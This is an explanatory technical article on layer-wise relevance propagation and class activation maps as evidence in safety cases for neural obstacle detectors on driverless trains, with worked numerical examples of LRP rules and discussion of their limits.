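# Layer-wise relevance propagation and class activation maps in the safety assurance of neural networks

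## What safety assurance asks of a neural network that detects objects

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and class activation maps (CAM) are methods for showing which parts of an image a neural network's output was based on. Both produce a heatmap, an image-shaped array of numbers usually viewed as a coloured overlay on the photograph. Engineers working on driverless trains and cars have proposed these heatmaps as evidence that the network processing the camera's images is safe to rely on. The strength of that evidence depends on what a safety assessor needs to know, and a driverless regional train is a convenient example.

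Railways call fully unattended running Grade of Automation 4. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska note in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) that underground metros and airport shuttles have run this way for decades because platform doors and secured tracks keep obstacles off the line. On an open regional line, people can walk onto the track almost anywhere, and with no driver in the cab, a camera and a neural network must detect them early enough for the train to brake. In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues held that conventional automation alone cannot do this. They saw machine learning as the most promising route, though it makes safety harder to demonstrate formally. Their work was part of safe.trAIn, a German project (2022 to 2025) that built a safety argument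 for a driverless regional train.

The obvious way to gather evidence is to run the network on images it was not trained on, count its mistakes and report them as a percentage. An assessor has several reasons to want more evidence than this.

One problem is how low the tolerable failure rate can be. For low-speed freight trains, Gleirscher and colleagues set the tolerable rate of missed obstacles at $10^{-7}$ per hour, or one in ten million hours, because such a train puts few people at risk. From the failure data available in 2023, they concluded that both neural networks and conventional image processing would misclassify at least about 2% of the time. If two obstacles or spells of degraded images occur per day, as they assume, a single network that misses 2% of them fails about once in 600 hours. A network ten times better would still exceed the tolerable rate by a factor of more than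 a thousand. They therefore propose three redundant modules with two detection channels each, and a train that brakes unless all three modules agree. With a 4% error rate per channel, they calculate a failure rate of about $3.4 \cdot 10^{-10}$ per hour, well below the target. But this calculation multiplies the modules' failure probabilities, so it holds only if the modules fail independently, and separate accuracy figures cannot establish that.

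A test also covers only what is in the test set. Zeller and colleagues contrast conventional software, which has to be correct in every corner case, with a model built from a data set that cannot contain them all. And an average treats all misses alike. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that failing to detect a vehicle close by may be hazardous while the same failure far away may be harmless. They propose counting patterns of error instead, for instance drives in which at least 30% of the camera frames contain a missed object within 20 metres. (A train needs a much longer distance to stop, so there the far misses count too.)

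Finally, the percentage of correct answers does not show why the network got them right. Suppose most training photographs of people on tracks come from level crossings. A network could learn to respond to the barriers and still score well on test photographs from the same crossings. It might then miss a person on open track, where there are no barriers. A feature such as the barrier, which predicts the label in the data but is not the object, is called a shortcut.

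### From pixels to class scores

Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional neural networks. An image enters as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, for example 5 by 5 for each colour. The layer slides each filter across the image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The results for each filter form a new grid called a feature map. A large value in this map means that the image patch at that position matches the filter's pattern, which might be a vertical edge.

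Two operations usually follow. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative value with zero, $\max(0, z)$. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. Pooling then shrinks the map, typically by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. The next convolutional layer takes all these feature maps as input, so its filters can combine edges into larger shapes, and each of its values depends on a larger area of the original photograph. Deep feature maps are coarse because the resolution drops repeatedly. If a network halves it five times, an image 640 pixels wide ends as a map with 20 columns.

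In a classifier, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. This raw score is the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

These numbers resemble probabilities, and people often treat them as such. Each depends on all the logits, so the value for "person" can rise merely because the logit for "signal post" fell.

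Training sets the filters by adjusting the network's weights in many small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels in the training data. Engineers choose the layers, the data and the loss, but not the features the network learns, and they generally cannot identify those features from the weights afterwards.

### From class scores to boxes

A classifier labels the image as a whole, while an object detector must also locate each object by drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around it. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an emergency brake for a simulated car around YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an established family of detectors that processes the whole image in one pass. YOLO divides the image into a grid of cells. For each cell, the network outputs candidate boxes, a confidence score for each box, and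 class scores for the object it may contain. Most candidates cover empty background and score low, so a threshold removes them. The remaining boxes often include several around the same person.

To compare boxes, engineers use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Testers commonly count a detection as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, so a detector's measured accuracy depends on the threshold they choose.

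A step called non-maximum suppression uses the same measure, IoU, to remove duplicate boxes. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a chosen limit, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. This usually works, but if two track workers stand close together, their boxes may overlap so much that the procedure deletes one of them. A person can therefore be missing from the final list because the network gave every candidate box a low score, or because a later step deleted a good candidate.

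### The safety case

The assessor receives a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, use the wider term assurance case. They cite the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which calls for an auditable document with systematic argument and explicit assumptions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) explains that an assurance case also covers properties such as security.

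The "stated use" is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The automotive definition, which Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) quote in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of particular road features. For a train, the list would include the lines, speeds, weather, lighting and kinds of obstacle. It can never be complete. Abrecht and colleagues observe that nobody can specify such a domain down to the level of pixels, and that new things keep appearing in it. Their example is the electric scooter, which was absent from many data sets, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian.

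Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of diagramming how a claim breaks into sub-claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. Claims are "goals", the reasoning that splits them is a "strategy", and the evidence at the bottom is a "solution". Other nodes record context and assumptions. The fragment below shows what part of the train's safety case might look like. Its first sub-goal adapts one that Schnitzer and colleagues worked out for a safe.trAIn network that finds the track in the image.

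- Goal: within the operational design domain, the detector reports people on the track reliably enough for the train to stop in time.
- Context and assumption: the written operational design domain; brakes that work as specified.
- Strategy: argue over each known weakness of the network separately.
- Sub-goal 1: the detector is robust against the adverse conditions in the domain, such as sensor noise, poor light, droplets on the lens, bad weather and partly hidden objects.
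- Solution for sub-goal 1: a test report showing that for every condition $i$, performance on a set of images $D_i$ with that condition reaches a threshold $v_i$ fixed beforehand.
- Sub-goal 2: the detector's output rests on the person and not on the surroundings.
- Solution for sub-goal 2: to be found.

Even the first solution is open to doubt. It depends on thresholds, and Schnitzer and colleagues concede that there is no general rule for setting them. They leave the choice to a team of safety, AI and railway experts, and warn that fixed thresholds for one component can create false confidence about the whole system. Salay and colleagues want the upper steps of such an argument to be strictly deductive. Generalising from samples would then happen only at the bottom, where evidence supports a claim, and all the uncertainty about the network would lie in the solutions.

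### Nine known weaknesses

A safety argument based on known weaknesses needs a list of them. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) provided one in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, drawing on their work on automated driving at the car supplier Bosch. They call the entries safety concerns, meaning underlying issues that either cause a network to fail or make its safety hard to assess.

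1. The data may be a poor approximation of the real world. Some conditions are over-represented, others absent, and a camera mounted at a slightly different angle changes every image.
2. The world changes after training, for example when new vehicles look different from old ones.
3. The network's behaviour is incomprehensible. Engineers can hardly trace a causal path from the pixels to the output, which hampers standard safety methods such as fault tree analysis.
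4. Behaviour in rare critical situations is unknown. Capturing them by chance would take an impractical amount of driving, and because a network works on pixel values and not on meanings, people cannot easily guess which situations it will find hard.
5. Confidence scores are unreliable. Networks tend to be overconfident, and those with ReLU can give arbitrarily high probabilities for inputs far from the training data.
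6. Networks are brittle. Noise, weather or a small rotation can change the output, and so can a sticker that an attacker places in the scene.
7. Test data may not be separate enough from training data. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, and developers who keep tuning against one test set end up fitting it.
8. Everything depends on the labels. Bad ones spoil the training and also make the test results misleading.
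9. The usual metrics ignore safety. If a car travelling at 30 km/h fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away, the metric counts this like a failure to detect someone directly in front of it.

Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the first list, later refined its nine items into fourteen and sorted them by whether they arise from the open world, the data, the network itself or its evaluation. Opacity is still on the list. They add that it leaves the assessor mostly with statistical tests of a black box, and the freight-train figures show the limits of that kind of evidence.

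### Where heatmaps enter

Willers and colleagues list one remedy for the third concern, which they call gray-box methods. These give partial insight into a network, for example by visualising the decisive parts of an input. A heatmap is one such visualisation. It displays an attribution, which gives each region of the image a number indicating how much that region contributed to one of the network's outputs. For the network trained on level crossings, a heatmap of the "person" score might show its highest values on the barrier. That would be a reason to suspect a shortcut even though the answer was correct.

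Each heatmap explains one output for one image. The same photograph has a different heatmap for the "signal post" score, and in a detector, each box has its own heatmap. High values on the person in one photograph therefore do not establish sub-goal 2, which concerns every image the train may encounter. Someone has to select images, compute many heatmaps and generalise from them, which involves the same sampling problems as an accuracy test.

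Opinions differ on how much a safety case needs explanations of a network's outputs. In *safe.trAIn*, their final report on the Düsseldorf University of Applied Sciences' part in the project, Geerkens and Sieberichs count LRP and CAM among the building blocks of a safety argument. Borg and colleagues claim sufficient evidence for their emergency brake without explanations of its networks' outputs, but that system ran only in a simulator and in a deliberately minimal operational design domain. Gleirscher and colleagues propose using pixel-level explanations to identify the pixels that were essential to each of a module's two channels, then testing whether the two sets are statistically independent. If the sets are independent, they treat the channels' errors as independent too. This inference is doubtful because two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a person in dark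 clothing at dusk.

Willers and colleagues expected less of gray-box methods. They think these methods can make a test result more informative, for instance when an engineer wants to know why the detector failed on a particular image, but cannot deliver an analytical safety evaluation. Even for the more limited use, they add, someone must first show that the method itself is trustworthy, which they call a non-trivial task.

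## How layer-wise relevance propagation works

Layer-wise relevance propagation produces a heatmap by distributing the network's score for a class over the pixels. It passes the score back through the layers, dividing it at every neuron, until all of it has reached the pixels.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP for neural networks and for bag-of-words models, an older kind of classifier that works with counts of local image features. They wanted to write the score $f(x)$ of an image $x$ as a sum with one term for each pixel $d$:

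$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d$$

The pixel's relevance, $R_d$, is positive if the pixel counted as evidence for the class and negative if it counted against it. In the maps for a bag-of-words model, blue sky seemed to contribute to the "aeroplane" score, which is the same kind of shortcut as the barrier at the level crossing.

### Passing the score back

A neuron, in what follows, is a single value in a feature map or a single output score, together with the weighted sum that produces it. With activations $a_i$ from the layer below, weights $w_{ij}$ and a bias $b_j$, neuron $j$ computes:

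$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j)$$

So $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$. LRP divides relevance according to these contributions, in four steps.

1. Run the image through the network and keep all the activations.
2. Choose one output and make its score the starting relevance. Bach and colleagues used the logit, not the softmax value.
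3. Divide the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron among its inputs, each receiving its share of the total input:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

4. Add up what each neuron receives from the neurons above it, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$. Then repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next layer down, until the pixels.

Later authors call the formula in step 3 LRP-0. ReLU needs no rule of its own, because the shares depend only on what went into the neuron. At a max-pooling step, all the relevance goes to the largest input. Computing the whole map takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas a method that covers up parts of the image has to run the network again for each part.

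If no relevance gets lost on the way, every layer adds up to the same total:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

This is the conservation property. It holds only approximately under step 3 as written, because $z_j$ includes the bias, whose share of the relevance is not passed to any pixel. Bach and colleagues calculate that the inputs of neuron $j$ together receive $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$. If the bias makes up a quarter of $z_j$, a quarter of that neuron's relevance is lost. One remedy is to omit the bias from the denominator, and *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes that this preserves the total.

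Conservation alone does not guarantee a useful explanation. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single formula, and they give a counterexample of a rule that satisfies the constraints but is useless. The rule distributes the score among the pixels in proportion to the absolute size of each pixel's contribution. The pixel values add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so the rule cannot show that some pixels support the class while others count against it.

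Maps with signed contributions can show evidence both for and against a class. Bach and colleagues trained a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.25% accuracy, then computed the map of the "6" score for an image of a 2. The lower part of the digit, which looks similar in a 2 and a 6, had positive relevance, while the arc at the top, which a 6 lacks, had negative relevance. The negative relevance outweighed the positive, and the score for "6" was below zero.

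### A network small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, all without biases:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2$$

For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the hidden values are $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, and the output is $y = 6 - 1 = 5$.

LRP-0 starts at the output, which has a relevance of 5. The contributions to the output were $6$ from $h_1$ and $-1$ from $h_2$, so $h_1$ receives $\frac{6}{5} \cdot 5 = 6$ and $h_2$ receives $\frac{-1}{5} \cdot 5 = -1$. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ contributed $1$ and $2$ to $h_1$, so $h_1$ passes $2$ to $x_1$ and $4$ to $x_2$. They contributed $-1$ and $2$ to $h_2$, so $h_2$, whose relevance is negative, passes $+1$ to $x_1$ and $-2$ to $x_2$. The input relevances are therefore $(3, 2)$, which still sum to 5.

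A quicker calculation gives the same numbers. Near this input both hidden neurons are active, so the network computes $2(x_1 + x_2) - (-x_1 + x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, is $(3, 1)$. Multiplying each rate by its input gives $(3, 2)$.

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 is equivalent to "gradient times input". Suppose the relevance of every neuron in some layer equals its activation times its gradient, $R_j = a_j g_j$. An active neuron has $a_j = z_j$, so the denominator in LRP-0 cancels, and neuron $i$ in the layer below receives $a_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$, where the sum runs over the active neurons. This is again the neuron's activation times its gradient. The assumption is true at the output, because the gradient of the score with respect to itself is 1, so it holds in every layer down to the input.

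### Other ways to divide

LRP-0 divides by $z_j$, which can be close to zero when large positive and negative contributions cancel. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small constant $\varepsilon$ with the same sign as $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

This is LRP-epsilon. The constant absorbs some relevance at each neuron, most of all where the sum was weak. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the hidden neurons of the small network receive $\frac{6}{6} \cdot 5 = 5$ and $\frac{-1}{6} \cdot 5 = -0.83$. From $h_1$ the inputs get 1.25 and 2.5, and from $h_2$ they get 0.42 and $-0.83$. Both end up at 1.67. A third of the score has disappeared, and so has the difference between the inputs. (An $\varepsilon$ of 1 is large here only because the activations are small.)

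Their second alternative treats the positive contributions $z_{ij}^+$ and the negative ones $z_{ij}^-$ separately, with sums $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

In this alpha-beta rule, $\alpha$ weights the evidence for a neuron's activity and $\beta$ weights the evidence against it. A common choice is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, which many later papers write without the minus sign as $\alpha_2\beta_1$. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), this choice worked well on CaffeNet, a fairly shallow image classifier, while $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

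The rule conserves relevance only where a neuron has inputs of both signs. With $\alpha = 2$, the rule doubles the positive share, but $h_1$ in the small network has no negative input to offset this, so the total relevance at the inputs is 15 instead of 5. Layers with hundreds of inputs rarely have this problem.

The case $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ has its own name, z-plus. It ignores negative contributions altogether:

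$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} R_j$$

In the small network, $h_1$ now receives the whole 5 and $h_2$ receives nothing. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ contributed to $h_1$ in the ratio 1 to 2, the result is $(1.67, 3.33)$. The larger share now goes to $x_2$, whereas under LRP-0 it went to $x_1$. This is because $x_1$ helped the score both by raising $h_1$ and by lowering $h_2$, which enters the output with a minus sign, and z-plus leaves out the effect through $h_2$.

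LRP-gamma lies in between. It keeps the negative contributions but enlarges the positive weights $w_{ij}^+$ by a factor $1 + \gamma$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)} R_j$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches z-plus.

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
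| LRP-epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| LRP-gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 2.44 | 2.56 | 5.00 |
| z-plus | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5.00 |

The two inputs matter equally by two other measures. Setting either one to zero while leaving the other alone lowers the output from 5 to 2. The Shapley value, a game theory measure that averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, is 2.5 for each. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* reports that larger values of $\gamma$, especially in the lower layers, bring LRP closer to the Shapley value in practice. In the small network, LRP matches the Shapley values exactly at a $\gamma$ of about 0.21 and moves away from them again as $\gamma$ increases further. I would not conclude much from a network with two inputs, but it shows that the ranking of inputs can depend on a setting that has nothing to do with the network.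 A heatmap in a safety case is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which rule produced it.

Pixels need a rule of their own. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, and zero means that the feature is absent. For a pixel, zero may simply mean black, and the rules above would give a black pixel no relevance at all, even if it belongs to a person in dark clothing. The pixel-layer rule from deep Taylor decomposition, usually written $z^B$, takes account of the lowest and highest values $l_i$ and $u_i$ that a pixel can have:

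$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left( x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - u_{i'} w_{i'j}^- \right)} R_j$$

The formula measures the pixel from its lowest possible value where the weight is positive, and from its highest where the weight is negative. A black pixel can then receive relevance if the filter responds to darkness. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer et al., 2019) describes a cruder alternative, the flat rule. It sets every $z_{ij}$ to 1, which spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over its input patch.

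### The deep Taylor justification

So far these rules look like reasonable inventions. Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive some of them from a principle.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function around a reference point by a linear formula, in which each input variable contributes the function's rate of change with respect to that variable times the variable's difference from its reference value. To explain a score, one uses a root, an input at which the function is zero, as the reference point, so that the terms add up approximately to the score. Bach and colleagues considered applying this to the whole network and saw that good roots are hard to find. The nearest root may look exactly like the original image to a person, so the difference explains nothing. A search along the line towards an image of another class passes through inputs that don't look like photographs.

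*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) replaces this one intractable problem with many easy ones, a separate expansion for each neuron. Take $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2)$ at the input $(1, 2)$, where its value is 1. It has many roots:

- Lowering $x_2$ until the neuron stops firing leads to $(1, 1)$. Only $x_2$ has moved, so it receives everything. This is z-plus.
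- The nearest root is $(1.5, 1.5)$, and from there each input receives half.
- The root $(0, 0)$ gives $-1$ to $x_1$ and $2$ to $x_2$, which is LRP-0.

The derivation thus requires choosing a root instead of a rule. This helps somewhat, because one can give reasons for preferring a particular root. For example, the root for z-plus stays within the values that a ReLU layer can produce and keeps all shares non-negative.

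But the argument needs several assumptions. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) state one of them, that a neuron's relevance is proportional to its activation. The factor of proportionality represents everything the rest of the network does with that activation. Their derivation holds it constant while the inputs move to the root, but in a real network it would change too. The neuron also needs a root that can be reached by lowering its inputs. If its bias is positive, it may still fire when all its inputs are zero, and then there is no such root. Finally, Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that the alpha-beta rule assumes positive activations, which are not guaranteed at the output. If the logit is negative, all the relevance in the map may have the wrong sign.

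*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* states only that LRP corresponds to a deep Taylor decomposition in some cases. Even in those cases, the theory justifies how relevance is divided at each neuron, but this does not show that the map built from millions of such divisions is a good account of the network.

### Different rules at different depths

The first applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. Using LRP-0 throughout works in shallow networks but produces noisy maps in deep ones. LRP-0 is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, and the gradient of a deep ReLU network can change erratically between neighbouring inputs, an effect known as gradient shattering. Using an alpha-beta rule throughout produces smooth maps, but they are nearly the same for every class.

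Practitioners gradually settled on a mixture of rules, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues call a composite strategy. In the fully connected layers near the output, where every neuron receives input from the entire layer below, they use LRP-epsilon with a small $\varepsilon$, or LRP-0. In the convolutional layers they use the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha$ equal to 1 or 2. In the first layer they use the flat rule or $z^B$. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* follows this pattern for tissue images, though with $\varepsilon = 1$.

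The idea is that signs matter most near the output, where features count for or against each class, while smoothness matters in the lower layers. In the small network, using LRP-0 at the output and z-plus below it gives $(2, 3)$, which differs from the earlier results.

People had judged the composite by looking at the maps. To measure it instead, Kohlbrenner and colleagues took images with hand-drawn boxes around the objects and computed the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box. They used CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007, which gave about 15,000 pairs of image and class because the images often contain several classes. They also used VGG-16, a deeper network, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Their baseline was a map that spreads relevance evenly over the image.

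The table gives the average percentage of relevance inside the box. "Small" objects have boxes that cover at most a quarter of the image.

| Rules | Pascal VOC, all | Pascal VOC, small | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread (baseline) | 32.2 | 10.0 | 54.7 | 12.8 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 48.0 | 23.6 | 63.2 | 23.6 |
| z-plus throughout | 40.3 | 16.3 | 69.9 | 30.6 |
| Composite, $\alpha = 1$, flat first layer | 53.5 | 30.1 | 69.0 | 34.7 |
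| Composite, $\alpha = 2$, flat first layer | 53.2 | 30.7 | 71.4 | 39.7 |

On Pascal VOC, the composite clearly performs best, and z-plus alone does worse than LRP-0 because it also assigns relevance to other objects in the image. On ImageNet, the composite with $\alpha = 1$ does slightly worse than plain z-plus over all objects but better on small ones, although the paper's summary describes the composite as clearly ahead throughout. Small objects are arguably the ones that matter for a railway, since a person seen from braking distance occupies few pixels.

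The measure has a more serious limitation for anyone looking for shortcuts, because it gives high scores to maps that place relevance on the object. If a network relies on the background, an accurate map should show that, and it would score badly. Kohlbrenner and colleagues saw this problem and tested whether their networks rely on the object. They painted over either the object or its surroundings with the average colour of the data set, and found that the logit fell much more when the object was covered. So, on average, both networks rely mainly on the object. They may still rely on the background in individual images, which are the ones an assessor is looking for.

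The flat rule can also be used beyond the first layer. Applying it to several of the lowest layers makes the map coarser, and applying it to all the convolutional layers leaves a blurred map that shows only roughly where the object is. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that this blurred map looks much like a class activation map.

### Batch normalisation and skip connections

The rules above assume layers that compute a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. Most modern networks contain other parts as well.

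Batch normalisation rescales each feature map to keep training stable. During training it uses the average and spread of the current batch of images, but afterwards these are fixed numbers. The layer then only subtracts a constant $m_j$, multiplies by a constant $s_j$ and adds a constant $t_j$. Engineers can therefore merge it into the convolution before it:

$$w'_{ij} = s_j w_{ij}, \qquad b'_j = s_j (b_j - m_j) + t_j$$

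The merged network computes exactly the same outputs, and LRP needs no extra rule for the normalisation. If the normalisation comes after the ReLU, it is merged into the next layer instead.

Skipping this step can distort the map. If $s_j$ is negative, the neuron fires because some inputs lowered the convolution's output. Merging flips the signs of the weights, so z-plus assigns relevance to those inputs. If z-plus is applied to the unmerged convolution, it wrongly assigns relevance to the inputs that raised the output. Two networks that behave identically thus get different heatmaps, depending on how their layers are arranged.

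A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, $y = F(x) + x$. Residual networks such as ResNet-50 consist largely of such blocks. At the addition, LRP has to divide relevance between two branches, the block and the skip connection. LRP-0 divides it in proportion to their contributions. If the branches contributed 3 and $-1$ to a sum of 2, and the relevance of the sum is also 2, they receive 3 and $-1$. Lee and Millan Arias propose using the absolute values of the contributions instead, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. This avoids division by a small number when the branches nearly cancel, but a branch that lowered the result now receives positive relevance. Bach and colleagues had used this same rule as their example of one that conserves total relevance but misleads.

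### Why maps for different classes look alike

Suppose the small network has a second output, $y' = h_1 + 2h_2$, for a second class. For the same input its score is $3 + 2 = 5$, equal to the first class's score. Near this input $y' = -x_1 + 3x_2$, so $x_1$ lowers the second class's score, and LRP-0 gives $(-1, 6)$. Z-plus gives $(1, 4)$ for the second class and $(1.67, 3.33)$ for the first. Both z-plus maps have only positive values and rank $x_2$ above $x_1$, so the second map doesn't show that $x_1$ lowered the score.

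In a photograph of a dog and a cat, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the z-plus maps for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" highlighted the same areas. They attribute this to z-plus following the inputs that made neurons fire strongly, which are largely the same whichever output one starts from. Each layer mixes the relevance further with non-negative shares, so differences between the outputs fade on the way down to the input. Mathematicians have proved that for some rules the maps become independent of the later layers.

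Gu, Yang and Tresp, whose work on this weakness Kohlbrenner and colleagues cite, answered it in 2018 with contrastive LRP. If the maps for all classes share a large common part, one can compute the map for the class of interest, compute another for its competitors, and subtract. With $K$ classes, and all maps scaled to the same total, a simple version is

$$R_i^{\text{contrast}} = R_i^{(c)} - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq c} R_i^{(k)}$$

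In the small network, subtracting the second class's z-plus map from the first's gives $(0.67, -0.67)$. This difference shows that $x_1$ favours the first class over the second and $x_2$ does the opposite, which neither map shows by itself. LRP-0 gives $(4, -4)$ for the same comparison, with the same signs.

However, a contrastive map shows only why the network scored "person" higher than "signal post". Features that support both, such as an upright shape against the sky, cancel out, even though the detector may depend on them. A background that raises the scores of several classes also disappears, so the map can hide the network's reliance on it.

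### Transformers

Many newer image classifiers are transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across them through attention. For each patch, an attention layer computes a weight for every patch, uses softmax to make the weights add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the patches' values. In matrix form this is $O = AV$, where $A$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the values.

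LRP's shares assume that weights are fixed and only the activations depend on the image. Here both factors depend on it. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adds rules for the product and for the softmax. As Lee and Millan Arias present it, each factor of the product receives half the relevance. For the attention weight from patch $j$ to patch $i$ this means

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip} \frac{R(O_{jp})}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}$$

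and the corresponding sum over $j$ gives the other half to $V_{ip}$. For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, whose relevance is $R'_i$, the rule is

$$R_i = x_i \left( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \right)$$

This second rule does not conserve total relevance. For instance, if all the softmax inputs are zero, all the relevance that reached the softmax disappears.

Dividing relevance equally between the two factors of a product also makes the explanation depend on where the programmer put the brackets, even though the function is the same. For example, computing $abc$ as $(ab)c$ gives half the relevance to $c$ and a quarter each to $a$ and $b$, while computing it as $a(bc)$ gives half to $a$.

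In tests, AttnLRP nevertheless does far better than the usual alternatives. Lee and Millan Arias compared methods on a vision transformer with 1,000 images. They blurred the patches that a method ranked as most relevant, four at a time, and recorded how the network's output fell. They then repeated this from the least relevant patches. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, so the area between the two curves is large. The area was 1.46 for AttnLRP and $-0.02$ for a random ranking. It was 0.10 for integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one.

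### Two recent variants

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, want to get rid of the division by small numbers and of settings such as $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$. Their rule multiplies where LRP-0 divides:

$$R_i = \frac{n_i}{N} \sum_j \frac{1}{M_j}\, a_i w_{ij} R_j$$

Here $M_j$ is the number of inputs to neuron $j$, $N$ is the number of neurons in the upper layer, and $n_i$ is the number of those neurons that neuron $i$ feeds. These numbers only keep the values from growing too large. But at skip connections, the method still has to rescale the two branches with a division to avoid artefacts in the map.

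Their diagnosis of LRP-0 applies to their formula, which omits the bias from the denominator. If the denominator includes the bias, a small value of it cancels with an equally small activation, as the derivation of gradient times input shows, so the noise must come from the gradient itself.

Under the new rule, the total relevance no longer equals the score. In the small network, the rule gives $(8.75, 12.5)$, which adds up to 21.25, or 4.25 times the score. Nyiri and Gibaru say that conservation holds up to a factor, but this factor depends on the input. Doubling both inputs raises it to 17. So one can compare pixels within a map, but not the amounts of relevance in maps of different images.

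Relative LRP was tested on handwritten digits against uneven grey backgrounds, using a small network with 98% accuracy. Only the most relevant pixels of each image were kept, the rest were blackened, and the network classified the result. With the 5% of pixels that had the largest absolute relevance, accuracy was above 98% for every digit. This is a good result, but the task was easy. The older rules also passed 95% quickly, so accuracy hardly distinguishes the methods. The case for relative LRP on these images depends more on how closely its maps follow the digit.

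DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias published in December 2025, mostly keeps the same rules but changes how software applies them. Existing libraries attach a rule to each type of layer, so every new architecture needs new code. The AttnLRP library, for example, needs an adapted copy of each model it supports. DynamicLRP instead attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Rules for 47 of these operations are enough for a wide range of networks. DynamicLRP finds the operations in the computation graph, the record that software like PyTorch keeps to calculate gradients.

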